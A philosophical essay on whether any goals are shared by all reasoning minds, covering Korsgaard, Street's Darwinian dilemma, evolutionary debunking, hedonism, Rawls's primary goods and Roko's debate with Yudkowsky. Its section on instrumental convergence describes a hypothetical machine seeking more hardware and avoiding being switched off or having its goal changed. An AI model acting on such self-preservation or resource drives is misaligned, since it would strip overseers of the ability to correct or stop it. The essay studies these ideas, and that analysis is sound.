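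3. Most of these identities are contingent. She might have had another profession, family or nation.
4. But she must have some such identity, because she is a reflective being who can't act without reasons. In treating any identity as a source of reasons, she treats it as important that beings of this kind have what they need in order to act.
5. She must therefore value her own humanity, meaning her nature as a being who reflects and acts on reasons.
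6. She must value the humanity of others too.

Korsgaard writes about humans, but her argument seems to apply to any being that reflects in this way. A clever bee's identity as a servant of her hive would be contingent, while her humanity, in this unusual sense of the word, would be shared with us. Humanity explains why any of the bee's goals can give her reasons, so it is not just another goal. Korsgaard does not claim that it always outranks those goals. Even if the argument succeeds, a bee and a human who both value humanity might still choose very differently when it conflicts with the good of the hive.

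The bee may not have to value her humanity for its own sake. Korsgaard writes in *Valuing Our Humanity* that we express the value we place on ourselves when we take what is good for us to be good absolutely. But the bee may not think anything is good because it is good for her. She may value the hive for its own sake, and value her ability to reflect only because it helps her serve the hive.

The step from valuing her own humanity to valuing everyone's is weaker still. Korsgaard herself denies that consistency is enough. If my humanity gives me reasons, consistency requires me to admit that your humanity gives you reasons, but not that it gives me any. The two mothers with sick children and one dose of medicine can each see that the other has the same reason to want it, and each will still want it for her own child.

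Korsgaard tries to close this gap by arguing that reasons are public. She draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that was impossible in principle to share. Using a word with a meaning involves following a rule that one can break, and a speaker who can bind herself to such a rule can also bind others to it. She thinks reasons work the same way. If someone calls your name in the street, you can walk on, but you will feel that you are ignoring him, and may call back that you are late. If you are tormenting a stranger and he asks how you would like it, you realise that you would resent being tormented and would think your tormentor ought to stop. You then have to admit that his objection counts in the same way, since each of you is just a person.

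But an agent can understand a reason without sharing it. An officer who intercepts an enemy order may know exactly what it requires of the enemy's soldiers and use this knowledge to ambush them, even though the order doesn't bind him.

Korsgaard anticipates the reply that people stop when someone calls them because humans are very susceptible to one another. This reply is especially damaging if we want to know what all minds share, because we would expect such susceptibility in a mammal that depends on its mother and lives in groups. An intelligent species whose young hatched and grew up alone might understand every word and feel no pressure to respond.

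### Why be an agent?

Gewirth and Korsgaard try to derive morality from commitments that anyone has just by being an agent, an approach called constitutivism. *Agency, shmagency* (Enoch 2006) argues that constitutivism can't explain why anyone should be moral, even if agents do have such commitments.

Suppose Korsgaard has proved that only those who value humanity count as agents. A woman who doesn't value it could accept the proof and conclude that she is a "shmagent". *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* describes a shmagent as someone who lacks the defining features of an agent but is otherwise as similar to one as possible. She could then ask why she should want to be an agent instead. The rules of chess forbid moving a rook diagonally, but if someone would rather play another game with the same pieces, the rules give her no reason not to. In *Shmagency Revisited*,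 Enoch says that the norms of agency may be as arbitrary as the desires we happen to have, unless we have an independent reason to be agents.

The usual reply is that agency differs from chess because nobody can stop being an agent while asking this question. A chess player can stop playing while she considers whether to continue. Someone who asks whether she has reason to be an agent is already weighing reasons, which is part of what agents do. Even deciding to give up agency, perhaps by taking a drug that will destroy her mind, is an exercise of agency.

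This shows that she can't raise the question from outside, but being unable to escape something doesn't by itself give it authority, just as having a tune stuck in your head doesn't oblige you to hum it. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* offers a better reply, that the nature of agency might give agents reasons even if nobody has a further reason to be an agent. That seems right, since every explanation of why something is a reason has to end somewhere. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also argues that philosophers have overestimated the objection, because both sides misunderstood where the norms of agency get their authority.

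Even so, these replies don't settle how much being an agent involves. Anyone who asks for reasons must be able to weigh them, and probably has to look for means to her ends. But she can ask why she should value humanity without already valuing it. If a constitutivist defines agency to include respect for others, some reflective planners won't be agents. If the definition covers all reflective planners, the constitutivist still has to show that respect for others follows from it, and Gewirth's and Korsgaard's arguments seem to fail at that point. Changing the definition also wouldn't change what any mind wants. The machine that calculates pi, Bostrom's example of how intelligence can serve almost any goal, would keep calculating whether or not we called it an agent.

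### Future Tuesdays and the coherent Caligula

If reason forbids some terminal goals, a person could be irrational even though his beliefs are true and his plans are sound. The man in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays seems to be an example. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that Tuesday's operation will hurt more, that he himself will suffer, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. He therefore passes Hume's test of true beliefs and sound plans, but Parfit objects that agony is no less worth avoiding because it falls on a Tuesday.

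Sharon Street defended the man in a 2009 paper. In her view, what an agent has reason to do depends on the values it happens to start with, and it makes a mistake only if its judgements conflict with the facts or with other values it holds. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains that she noticed the man's case can be understood in different ways. In one version, his preferences change at midnight, so that his earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict, and when Tuesday comes he bitterly regrets booking the operation.

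Such a man would be easy to exploit. Suppose his operation is on Wednesday. On Monday he pays £5 to move it to Tuesday, because he doesn't yet care about pain on Tuesday. On Tuesday he does care, so he pays £100 to move it back to Wednesday. He has spent £105 to keep his original appointment. If he looks irrational in this version, it may be because his preferences conflict over time rather than because he is wrong about pain.

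We could instead imagine that he doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays even while he feels it. But then it is doubtful that he is in agony at all, so there may be no suffering for him to ignore.

The disagreement is clearest in a version of the case where Tuesday's pain feels as terrible as any other, but the man always judges, even while he is screaming, that it wasn't worth avoiding. He never pays to move the operation back. Parfit would say that the man is still overlooking a reason. Farnam Street's *Does Anything Matter?* gives Parfit's argument that, just as we can see that 1 + 1 = 2, we can see that we have a reason to avoid future agony, whether or not we care about it now.

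Most people probably share Parfit's reaction. But natural selection would have eliminated animals that ignored pain one day a week, so we would find the man's attitude absurd whether or not it was a mistake. Street has developed this point into a general argument against objective values. Parfit may still be right, but he can't point to any of the man's beliefs or values that would lead the man to change his mind. If there is a reason to avoid Tuesday's agony, it applies to him even though it isn't part of his goal system.

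Street also discusses a more disturbing example, introduced by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, of an ideally coherent Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs, and none of his other goals conflict with this one. Street accepts that Caligula would have reason to torture people, though the rest of us would have reason, given our own values, to stop him. Parfit thinks everyone has some reason to prevent the agony of others, so he would say Caligula is making a terrible mistake.

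Calling Caligula coherent assumes that Gewirth's and Korsgaard's arguments fail, so he can't simply serve as a counterexample to them. If Gewirth were right, Caligula would contradict himself every time he chained up a victim, but the contradiction is hard to find. He protects his own freedom because he needs it to torture people, and he expects his victims to attack him if they can. He enjoys their pleas because he understands them. Kant's test seems more promising, because in a world where everyone tortured at will, Caligula would soon be a victim. But if he cared only about how much suffering there was, whoever suffered, he could gladly will that world. Michael Smith argues that fully rational agents would come to want the same things, but someone would still have to show which of Caligula's beliefs or desires would start to change his mind.

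### What consistency requires

These arguments leave two fairly secure requirements. An agent's preferences should be consistent, unlike the animal's circular preferences among patch, herd and burrow. And an agent that wants something should do what it believes is necessary to get it, or stop wanting it.

Consistency of this kind can't favour kindness over cruelty. Suppose a saint cares only about reducing suffering, and the utility function U represents her preferences. An agent with every preference reversed has the utility function −U and cares only about increasing suffering. If the saint never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, neither does her opposite. Both rank gambles by expected utility. Any rule of consistency that treats a ranking and its reverse alike will allow both or forbid both. The requirement to take the necessary means to one's ends doesn't favour the saint either, because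 it doesn't determine which ends to have. Someone who wants to be a torturer but can't stand the sight of blood can meet this requirement by getting used to blood or by giving up torture.

Consistency can demand more from agents who already blame others and make claims on them. A slaveholder who denounces his king for violating the natural liberty of all men must find a relevant difference between himself and his slaves, withdraw his complaint or set them free. Korsgaard's question to the tormentor works the same way, because he would *resent* being tormented, not merely dislike it. The hare in flight may feel no resentment, in which case the question wouldn't trouble it.

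Reason may give some moral guidance to many members of evolved social species, if Bostrom is right that such creatures tend to resent free-riders. But the guidance depends on which claims they already make. Yudkowsky's aliens could sincerely say that their own parents would have been right to eat them, and then the humans would have no inconsistency to point out.

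## Impartial concern and pleasure as candidates for the shared part

Another way to look for the universal part of a mind's goals is to set aside the values that natural selection explains, such as loving one's own children more than other people's. Whatever remains is a candidate for what any reasoning mind would accept.

Sorting values by whether natural selection explains them can go wrong in both directions. Selection might explain a value that many kinds of minds share, such as a dislike of being cheated. A value that selection doesn't explain may be an accident of culture. For example, selection probably didn't favour monks' vows of silence, but that doesn't give us reason to expect intelligent bees to take them.

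Philosophers who sort values this way therefore add a claim about evidence. An evolutionary debunking argument holds that a moral belief loses its support if selection would have produced it whether or not it was true. Compare a faulty smoke alarm that rings all day. In terms of probability,

odds of a fire after hearing the alarm = odds before × P(ringing if there is a fire) / P(ringing if there is none).

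If the alarm rings whether or not there is a fire, the fraction is 1 and the odds of a fire don't change. There could still be a fire. Similarly, a successful debunking argument shows that our conviction is no evidence for a moral belief, but not that the belief is false.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, used the origins of our values to argue against realism about value. She defines realism as the view that some truths about what is good or right hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection.

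Street begins with the influence of natural selection on our values. People everywhere tend to think they have reason to help their relatives and return favours. Hardly anyone thinks that being helped is a reason to harm the helper, and ancestors who thought so would have left few descendants. Street claims that people inherit basic tendencies, like the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its young, rather than complete moral judgements. These tendencies strongly influence what people later judge on reflection. If we had evolved like lions, whose males kill cubs that aren't their own, we might not hold such killings against anyone. If we had evolved like social insects, we might think our own survival good only when it served the community.

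The realist has to explain how these selection pressures relate to the moral truth. If they are unrelated, most of our evaluative judgements are probably wrong, and any that are right are right only by luck. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. We can reflect on our judgements, but Street points out that we can test them only against other evaluative judgements, together with the non-evaluative facts. If selection distorted all our evaluative judgements, we would be relying on distorted judgements to correct the distortion.

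If there is instead a relation, Street argues, the realist must say that our ancestors survived and reproduced more successfully because they could detect moral truths. She calls this the tracking account, and she thinks another explanation is simpler and better. On this explanation, a moral judgement connects a situation with a useful response, somewhat as a Venus flytrap's mechanism snaps the trap shut on an insect. Ancestors who judged that they should care for their children left more descendants because they did care for them, and the explanation doesn't require the judgement to be true. The tracking account also leaves it unclear why grasping moral truths would help anyone survive, and it doesn't explain why people tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, a tendency that many people now consider mistaken.

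Street concludes that we should give up realism rather than our values. She holds that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things. If she is right, nothing can be valuable for a clever bee unless it follows from something the bee already values.

Some philosophers think realism can survive the dilemma. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) argues that the three main objections to tracking are flawed. According to *Reason monolithism* (2023), T. M. Scanlon's kind of realism doesn't need a tracking relation but faces a different Darwinian dilemma.

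Tracking raises a further problem for anyone looking for values all minds share. If selection led our ancestors towards the moral truth, we might expect it to have led the ancestors of lions and bees there too, but their tendencies are very different from ours. A realist could reply that different conduct is right for creatures who live differently, just as a surgeon and a judge have different duties. The shared part would then be some deeper principle behind these duties. But a bee could have the right tendencies for a bee without grasping that principle.

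### The selective argument for benevolence

Peter Singer hoped that evolutionary explanations would discredit some moral beliefs but not others. In his 2005 article *Ethics and Intuitions*, he used the evolutionary origins of common intuitions to cast doubt on those that conflict with utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about as much well-being as possible, whoever has it.

In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) applied this strategy to a problem raised by Henry Sidgwick. He found two principles rationally compelling. Rational egoism holds that each person has reason to promote only her own good, while universal benevolence holds that nobody's good matters more than anyone else's "from the point of view of the universe". The two principles often require different actions, and he could not show that reason favoured either.

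The philosopher Guy Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, sets out their solution in detail. Its main steps are roughly these:

1. We shouldn't rely on a moral intuition if an evolutionary process, or any other process that doesn't track the truth, plausibly explains why we have it.
2. Selection explains why people believe in egoism and in partiality towards their family.
3. Selection doesn't explain belief in universal benevolence, which people reach by reasoning.
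4. The capacity to reason evolved, but it can grasp moral truths.
5. So benevolence keeps its support, while egoism and partiality lose theirs.

A formula shows how this would divide a person's goals. Suppose a mother's utility is

U = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ,

where each g is how well some individual's life goes and each w is the weight she gives that individual. She might give her daughter a weight of 10 and every stranger a weight of 1. Benevolence requires the weights to be equal. If the argument works, the extra 9 comes from her biology, and any mind that reasons well could agree on equal weights.

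### Whether selection explains benevolence

Natural selection may help explain the origin of impartial ideas, even though it would hardly favour a mother who gave her child's dinner to two hungry strangers. A belief can spread without people acting on it. Someone who praises impartiality may gain a reputation for fairness and still feed her own family first. Kahane also notes that utilitarian benevolence builds on basic moral sentiments, such as sympathy, that are probably products of selection.

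The explanation doesn't have to be biological either, since the first step rules out any process that doesn't track the truth. Enke's study of folklore found more stories about universal moral values among groups that traded more. If impartial ideas spread because they made it easier to deal with strangers, their usefulness would explain why people hold them, whether or not they are true.

These explanations are speculative, but so is the claim that none exists. Kahane says we should be as suspicious of "comforting just not so stories" as of the usual just-so stories about evolution. He also notes that authors' opinions about which views evolution can explain tend to match the moral views they already hold. Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, argues that the success of debunking arguments depends on empirical claims about how moral judgement evolved. If so,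 a philosopher can't establish the third step just by finding benevolence reasonable.

Selection may well explain the belief that we should give *priority* to ourselves and our relatives, but egoism claims that we have reason to promote *only* our own good. Kahane doubts that selection explains this claim, since pure egoists would probably have done badly in the small, close communities of our ancestors. If he is right, egoism survives the argument as well as benevolence does, and Sidgwick's problem returns. Roger Crisp (2025), in an article that borrows de Lazari-Radek and Singer's title, also finds egoism more vulnerable than utilitarianism, but partly because of assumptions about personal identity, which is a separate argument that doesn't depend on sorting beliefs by origin.

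Street's social insects raise a more general difficulty. A clever worker bee might find it obvious that her own life counts for no more than any other in the hive. Her impartiality would extend only to the hive, so it would not be universal benevolence. If she discounted beliefs that selection explains, she would have to discount this one, and she might be left with some odd belief that selection doesn't explain, such as that she matters more than the hive. A human who followed the same method would discount self-preference and keep impartiality. The method therefore doesn't isolate a part common to both of them. They would agree only if reasoning led them both to benevolence from their different starting points.

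### Whether evolved reason can grasp moral truths

De Lazari-Radek and Singer think that selection favoured a general ability to reason because it was useful in many ways, and that people can also use this ability to discover what is right. People similarly do astrophysics with abilities that evolved for other purposes.

Street considers this reply. She thinks grasping independent moral truths would take a sophisticated, specialised ability, which is no more likely than the human eye to have arisen by accident. If it didn't arise by accident, the realist must explain how a simpler version evolved, and this brings back the tracking account.

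Her comparison with the eye may be too strong, because people can apply general logic to many subjects without a special organ for each. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* makes the related point that if people sometimes accept a moral claim because they recognise good reasons for it, a purely causal history of the belief will leave something out, as it would for a competent mathematician's beliefs. But the comparison with mathematics assumes that there are moral truths to recognise. Mathematical errors also tend to cause trouble that people can notice without already agreeing about mathematics, as when a bridge collapses because someone miscalculated its load, whereas there is no similar test for someone who gives strangers too little weight.

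A mother can work out by general reasoning that her daughter's pain is no more intense than another child's, and that every parent stands in the same relation to some child. She can accept both points and still think that this relation gives her a special reason to help her daughter. To conclude that it doesn't, she needs another premise about what matters, and the ability to reason doesn't supply one by itself.

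Many people say that their belief in partiality survives careful reflection, and Sidgwick found egoism as plausible as benevolence. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could reply that evolution only makes these views seem rational. But Kahane points out that someone could say the same about the belief that pain is bad. And a philosopher who could prove by reasoning alone that partiality is a mistake wouldn't need the evolutionary argument.

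### Benevolence needs an account of what is good

Benevolence determines the weights in the formula but not g, the good of each individual. De Lazari-Radek and Singer admit that without a theory of well-being the principle is "empty of content". Utilitarians usually take g to be pleasure and the absence of suffering.

Kahane's main objection is that selection explains the belief that pain is bad at least as easily as it explains partiality. Street had asked readers to imagine a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking, and how few descendants it would leave. If we discard every intuition that selection explains, we have to discard the intuition that suffering is bad. Giving everyone equal weight would not replace that intuition, because the coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible, whoever suffers, is perfectly impartial.

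De Lazari-Radek and Singer can't treat whether selection explains our beliefs about well-being as a separate problem. A tendency to favour one's child changes behaviour only if one also has some idea of what is good for the child. A mother who favoured her daughter but had no view about whether burns were bad for the girl would not pull her away from the fire. So selection must have favoured the two together, and anyone who says it explains partiality is in effect saying it also explains our basic beliefs about well-being.

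They responded that if selection can explain every theory of well-being, none has an advantage, and we can go back to whatever other reasons we had for preferring one. Kahane compares this to members of a cult who disagree about why their leader is great. If they discover that they all believe in his greatness because someone brainwashed them, they shouldn't simply resume the argument, because they have lost their reason to think he is great at all.

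A few accounts of the good life might survive the test. Kahane mentions ascetic contemplation of philosophical truths, celibate communion with God, and a kind of aesthetic perfectionism whose followers might even revel in pain. We could promote one of these impartially, but few utilitarians would want to. If they refuse because suffering is obviously bad, they are relying on the kind of intuition that their method requires them to distrust.

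Utilitarians can escape the debunking argument by giving up realism about value. If value depends on our attitudes, the fact that selection shaped those attitudes doesn't cut us off from the truth about value, so we can go on believing that pain is bad, but we can also go on believing in partiality. Kahane had argued earlier, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), that such arguments presuppose objective moral truths and, if they work, require a radical revision of our values.

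His dilemma doesn't rely on disputed biology, since it grants de Lazari-Radek and Singer their evolutionary claims and still denies them their conclusion.

### The third-factor reply

Some realists deny that evolution debunks moral beliefs even if selection never tracked the truth. Kahane discusses versions of this view by David Enoch, who raised the shmagency objection, and by Erik Wielenberg and Knut Skarsaune. Enoch's version assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favoured creatures whose evaluative beliefs helped them survive, so it tended to produce the belief that survival is good. If the assumption is true, so is the belief. A third factor, survival, connects the belief to the moral truth, much as one radio signal can make two clocks agree, even though the truth didn't cause the belief and the belief didn't make it true.

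Skarsaune applies the idea to pain. If pain is bad, natural selection led us to a true belief about it. If it isn't, our values are badly mistaken, whatever their history. He argues that realism is compatible with either possibility.

The obvious objection is that Enoch assumes a moral truth in order to defend our moral beliefs. Defenders of his reply answer that we can't show perception or mathematics to be reliable either without relying on some perceptual or mathematical beliefs. This is a reasonable answer to a general sceptic, but as Kahane says, a believer in partiality can use the same method. She assumes that parents have special duties to their children, notes that selection led parents to think so, and concludes that selection led them to the truth.

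A clever bee could do the same, starting from the assumption that the good order of the hive matters most. The reply may therefore entitle each species to stay confident in its own values, but it doesn't help identify which of those values other species share.

### Pleasure as a value with two layers

Pleasure suggests a different kind of division. On this proposal, a creature's ancestry determines what pleases it, but the goodness of pleasure is evident to any mind that feels it. Dung flies, for example, seek out what disgusts us, but if a fly feels pleasure at all, its pleasure may feel good, as ours does.

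Suppose a human and a clever bee must decide how to use a meadow:

| | Human's pleasure | Bee's pleasure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picnic ground | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Clover | 2 | 6 | 8 |

If a human and a bee each care only about their own pleasure, the human wants the picnic ground and the bee wants the clover. If both care about pleasure wherever it occurs, both prefer the clover, although the human would enjoy the picnic ground more. They then share a goal without sharing any tastes, and neither has to subtract one part of its goals from the other.

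The total makes sense only if the two columns use the same scale, which was the difficulty with Ann and Ben. A hedonist can say that the intensity of a pleasure is a real feature of experience and not just a number we assign to explain choices. The comparison would then have a correct answer, though it might be very hard to find.

### Sinhababu's argument from introspection

In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, Neil Sinhababu argues that the goodness of pleasure is the only moral truth we can know directly. His argument starts from the assumption that when two people contradict each other on a moral question, at least one of them is wrong. People disagree about morality so widely that a great many moral beliefs must then be false. In the *Odyssey*, for instance, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for being insolent and sleeping with his mother's suitors, and the poem treats this as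 a minor event in a happy ending.

Sinhababu recommends keeping only those moral beliefs that come from an unusually reliable process. Likewise, if most people's watches showed different times, we would trust a watch only if we had special reason to think it accurate. He thinks the only such process for moral beliefs is looking inward to see what an experience is like. Someone who looks at a lemon can tell that her experience of yellow is bright, and someone who enjoys its taste can tell that her pleasure is good. Experiences that are exactly alike have the same intrinsic properties, so if her pleasure is good, the same pleasure in anyone else is good too.

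People sometimes believe that a pleasure is bad, as when they feel ashamed of enjoying sex. Sinhababu attributes such beliefs to guilt or disgust, which he considers unreliable sources of moral belief.

He also answers Street by arguing that creatures that could tell what they were experiencing were more likely to survive, so selection favoured accurate introspection, and knowledge of pleasure's goodness came with it. This knowledge is a more promising by-product of selection than a general ability to grasp moral truths, because introspection doesn't require access to anything outside the mind. The argument would also answer Kahane's dilemma, since it supports the badness of pain without supporting partiality. A mother can learn through introspection what her love feels like, but not whether her daughter has a stronger claim to help than other children.

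All this depends on whether introspection reveals that pleasure is *good*, as well as what it feels like. In a footnote, Kahane distinguishes knowing what pain feels like from knowing that it is bad. Natural selection gave us a strong tendency to believe that pain is bad whenever we feel it, so we can't be confident that the belief comes from introspection alone. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds that if the value of pleasure is something beyond the feeling, we can't learn about that value just by having the feeling.

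Sinhababu avoids Carlsmith's objection by identifying goodness with pleasure, much as chemists identify water with H₂O. But he accepts that someone could notice a property without recognising it as goodness, just as people drank water without knowing that it was H₂O. He therefore needs a further argument that the property we notice in pleasure is moral goodness.

### Whether pain is bad apart from our dislike of it

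Street anticipated that realists would appeal to pain. She describes patients who, after certain drugs or operations, report that they still have the same sensation but it no longer bothers them. Realists have to decide whether this sensation is still pain.

If pain is only a sensation, a creature can be in pain without minding it. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a drug and comes to enjoy the sensation. He may still have good reason to let the leg heal, since he needs to walk, but it is hard to believe that the sensation itself gives him a reason to end it. If the sensation is no longer pain once he enjoys it, then dislike is part of what makes something pain. The badness of pain then depends on an evaluative attitude, which realists deny. Street thinks a similar argument applies to pleasure.

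Sinhababu replies that she doesn't consider pleasure and displeasure as felt qualities, which he calls hedonic tones. He could say that the drug removes the unpleasant tone and leaves some other sensation. This is plausible, but it leaves open whether a creature could have exactly the unpleasant feeling we have in agony and seek more of it. If it could, the realist must explain why selection made us avoid the feelings that are really bad.

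If no creature could, Street's point does less damage to the idea of a shared part than to realism. Every mind that feels pain would then have some motive to stop it, whatever its ancestry and whatever makes pain bad. But each creature's motive would be to stop its own pain, just as each of the two mothers wanted the medicine for her own child.

### Minds that feel nothing

Pleasure and pain probably evolved because they steered animals towards food and away from injury. Pleasure could still be good despite this origin, just as there are real things to see even though sight evolved. But the origin raises the question of which minds have such feelings. Pulling a hand away from a hot surface by reflex doesn't require pleasure or pain, and neither does the closing of a flytrap. An intelligent agent, such as Bostrom's hypothetical machine that calculates digits of pi, might also pursue its goals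 without feelings.

Such a machine could learn that people call their pleasures good, but it would have no pleasures of its own to examine, so by Sinhababu's standards it would lack the only reliable evidence about morality. In *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*, he limits his claim about universal value to beings who can be pleased or displeased and who take these feelings to be about objective features of the world. These include solitary creatures, for whom the rules of cooperation hardly matter, but exclude some possible rational agents.

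### Other people's pain

Even among minds that feel, "my pain is bad for me" doesn't by itself establish "your pain gives me a reason to act". Street discusses only the first claim, because she thinks it is easier for realists to defend. Sinhababu's comparison with brightness doesn't establish the second. I can accept that your experience of a lemon is as bright as mine without wanting more brightness in the world. I can also accept that your headache feels as bad as mine and still ask why I should fetch you an aspirin. I can tell by introspection that my own headache feels bad, but it would presumably feel the same whether it was bad only for me or bad from everyone's point of view.

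Sinhababu's later paper offers another argument for valuing everyone's pleasure. He defines the good as what *should* please all beings who can have such feelings, and argues that a feeling is as it should be when it is accurate. His standard of accuracy, which is the same for everyone, is resemblance. A portrait is accurate if it looks like the sitter, and sadness for a friend who is actually happy is inaccurate because it doesn't resemble what she feels. Hope is pleasant, so it is accurate about pleasant things. He concludes that everyone should hope for more pleasure in the world, whoever has it.

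An accurate feeling may not have to resemble what it is about. Fear of a cliff edge is unpleasant and seems accurate, but the cliff feels nothing. Sinhababu could reply that the fear is about the pain of falling. A more serious problem is that he prefers resemblance largely because other natural standards would make the same feeling accurate about different things for different creatures. This assumes that there is a universal standard to find. Someone who doubts that could accept his reasoning and conclude that nothing has universal moral value, a position he considers false but coherent.

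His conclusion would also require people to override many of their other values. He welcomes the idea of covering lifeless planets with plants engineered to feel great pleasure. Many people would rather have their descendants settle those planets, but in his view that preference has no independent moral support.

### From belief to motive

If one of these arguments succeeded, people could go on believing in universal benevolence or in the goodness of pleasure after learning about evolution. But this would not give them a positive reason to hold the belief, since it could still be faulty in other ways. It also would not show that every mind has a motive to act on the belief.

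Sinhababu himself holds that moral beliefs don't motivate anyone without a desire. A gay man who believes that homosexuality is wrong doesn't become attracted to women as a result. Similarly, Caligula could examine his own pain, conclude that his victims' pain is just as bad, and continue to torture them, perhaps enjoying it more because he knows how bad their pain is.

Street assumes a closer connection, in which creatures tend to be motivated by their evaluative judgements. If she is right, Caligula would have some motivation to spare his victims once he judged that he had reason to. But nothing in his values would lead him to that judgement.

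## Means that every agent needs as a candidate for the shared part

Even if minds don't all share a terminal goal, they might share instrumental goals, because some things help with almost any project. A saint, a torturer and a machine that calculates the digits of pi may have no terminal goal in common, but money could help all three.

### Rawls's primary goods

The political philosopher John Rawls relied on this idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it, or even what they would want out of life. To give such people a basis for choosing, he listed "primary goods", which he presumed a rational person wants whatever else she wants. They include rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and a basis for self-respect. A person can prefer more of these goods to less without knowing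 whether she will turn out to be a nun or a banker.

Rawls recognised that the nun may not want a larger income once she learns who she is, but pointed out that nobody would force her to accept it. The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that primary goods don't serve every idea of a good life equally well, because they suit people with individual plans better than people who can live well only in a particular kind of community. The nun can give away her own money, but she may still find it hard to keep a convent going in a society of free and wealthy individuals.

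Rawls later described primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens. This makes the list easier to defend, but also makes it depend on a moral ideal of citizenship that an intelligent hive-bee might not share.

### The claim extended to all minds

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008, and later Bostrom, made a similar claim about minds of any kind, though they were thinking mainly of artificial ones. Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some things would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. The machine that calculates pi will produce more digits if it has more hardware and nobody switches it off or changes its goal.

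*Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses plastic production as an example of an instrumental goal. People make a lot of plastic because it is useful, not because they love making it. Similarly, we might predict what a strange mind would find useful without knowing what it wants for its own sake.

The thesis predicts agreement only about means, so it is compatible with Bostrom's view that intelligence can serve almost any goal. Anyone who uses the thesis to argue for a shared terminal goal has to explain how something useful as a means becomes an end in itself.

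### Roko's universal instrumental values

In 2008 a blogger who called himself Roko proposed, roughly, that we should adopt as terminal values whatever a large majority of agents would pursue as a means. He called these "universal instrumental values" and gave creativity as an example. He considered them more objective than a list of things humans happen to value, such as health, pleasure and knowledge.

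Yudkowsky answered Roko in *Invisible Frameworks*, a post of 22 August 2008. He began by arguing that no action appeals to all possible minds. Whatever a button does, there could be a mind whose only goal is not to press it. Roko could say that *most* minds would press a button that supplied free energy, but he would first have to decide how much weight to give each possible mind.

Yudkowsky then argued that turning means into ends defeats their purpose. Nearly every agent finds it useful to travel, so by Roko's rule we should value travel for its own sake and drive around without a destination. Yudkowsky suspected that Roko had considered only means that humans find attractive. One reader added that most agents would also find it useful to destroy every agent with different goals. Another replied that this seems useful only if we ignore how difficult it would be. That may be true, but then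 Roko's rule makes the value of killing depend partly on how easy it is.

Yudkowsky also accused Roko of counting the same value twice. Suppose a woman wants only a chocolate cake for its own sake, and it is worth 10 to her. She wants cocoa to make the cake, and a drive to the shop to get the cocoa. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* explains that adding up such values gives no meaningful total, since the value of the cake may be counted several times. If she valued the drive, the cocoa and the cake at 10 each for their own sakes, she would prefer a drive and a tin of cocoa, together worth 20, to a cake from a neighbour, worth 10.

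Philosophers usually think that a means gets its value from the end it serves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality*, reasons for ends "transmit" to reasons for means. For example, a woman who wants cocoa only to bake a cake has no reason to fetch it once a neighbour has brought her a cake.

### Why universality should matter to an agent

Yudkowsky mainly objects to Roko's claim to objectivity. A question can have the same answer whoever asks it, and an agent may still not care about that answer. This is true of "How many agents would find this useful?", once we have settled how to weight possible minds and classify their actions, and of "How much health is there in this town?", once we have defined health precisely. A machine that wants only paperclips could learn that nearly all agents find travel useful without gaining any reason to value travel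 for its own sake.

He compared Roko to the Pebblesorters, an imaginary species that cares only whether the number of pebbles in a heap is prime. They reject a heap of 91 because 91 is 7 × 13, which is true everywhere. Roko would immediately ask why it matters whether the number is prime, but he didn't ask why it matters whether a goal is universal.

Yudkowsky thought that evolution had given humans a tendency to look for arguments that would persuade anyone. If so, our preference for universal values may itself be part of what biology gave us. This matters for dividing a mind's goals because people often hope that finding the universal part will tell them which of their goals deserve the most weight. A clever bee could make the same division and care more about the part peculiar to her hive. Yudkowsky said that people have no more reason to be guided by universality than by their concern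 for health or happiness, but he didn't say that they should stop caring about it.

Roko first replied that Yudkowsky's standard was impossible to meet. No theory could be objectively right if every possible mind had to accept it, because some possible machine answers "I disagree" to everything. Roko thought that other criteria might still single out certain values, which he suggested calling "objectively canonical". He was right that such a machine can't refute a theory, but Yudkowsky didn't think it could. Yudkowsky argued that a value's universality is a reason to adopt it only for someone who already cares about universality.

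After long thought, Roko largely accepted this. He wrote that finding universality compelling is itself a preference, which an agent can reject, and that objective morality is nonsense. He thought the idea of canonical values could probably be saved, but asked who would care. He also said he had never wanted to build an artificial mind around these values and had been trying to formalise the philosophy of transhumanism.

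### Goal system zero

Richard Hollerith, who took part in the same discussion, had been working for longer on a related idea, "goal system zero". An agent with this system tries to increase the security of whatever process carries out its goals. It would probably build very powerful computers and send machines away from Earth in every direction at a large fraction of the speed of light. It also tries to improve its understanding of reality, mainly through physics and cosmology.

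An agent could want to survive and learn for their own sake, so having only these goals is more coherent than driving around without a destination. One reader expected any machine that could reflect on itself to end up with similar goals, after seeing that all its others were arbitrary. But learning that a goal is arbitrary is no reason to abandon it, and wanting security and an understanding of physics for their own sake is just as arbitrary.

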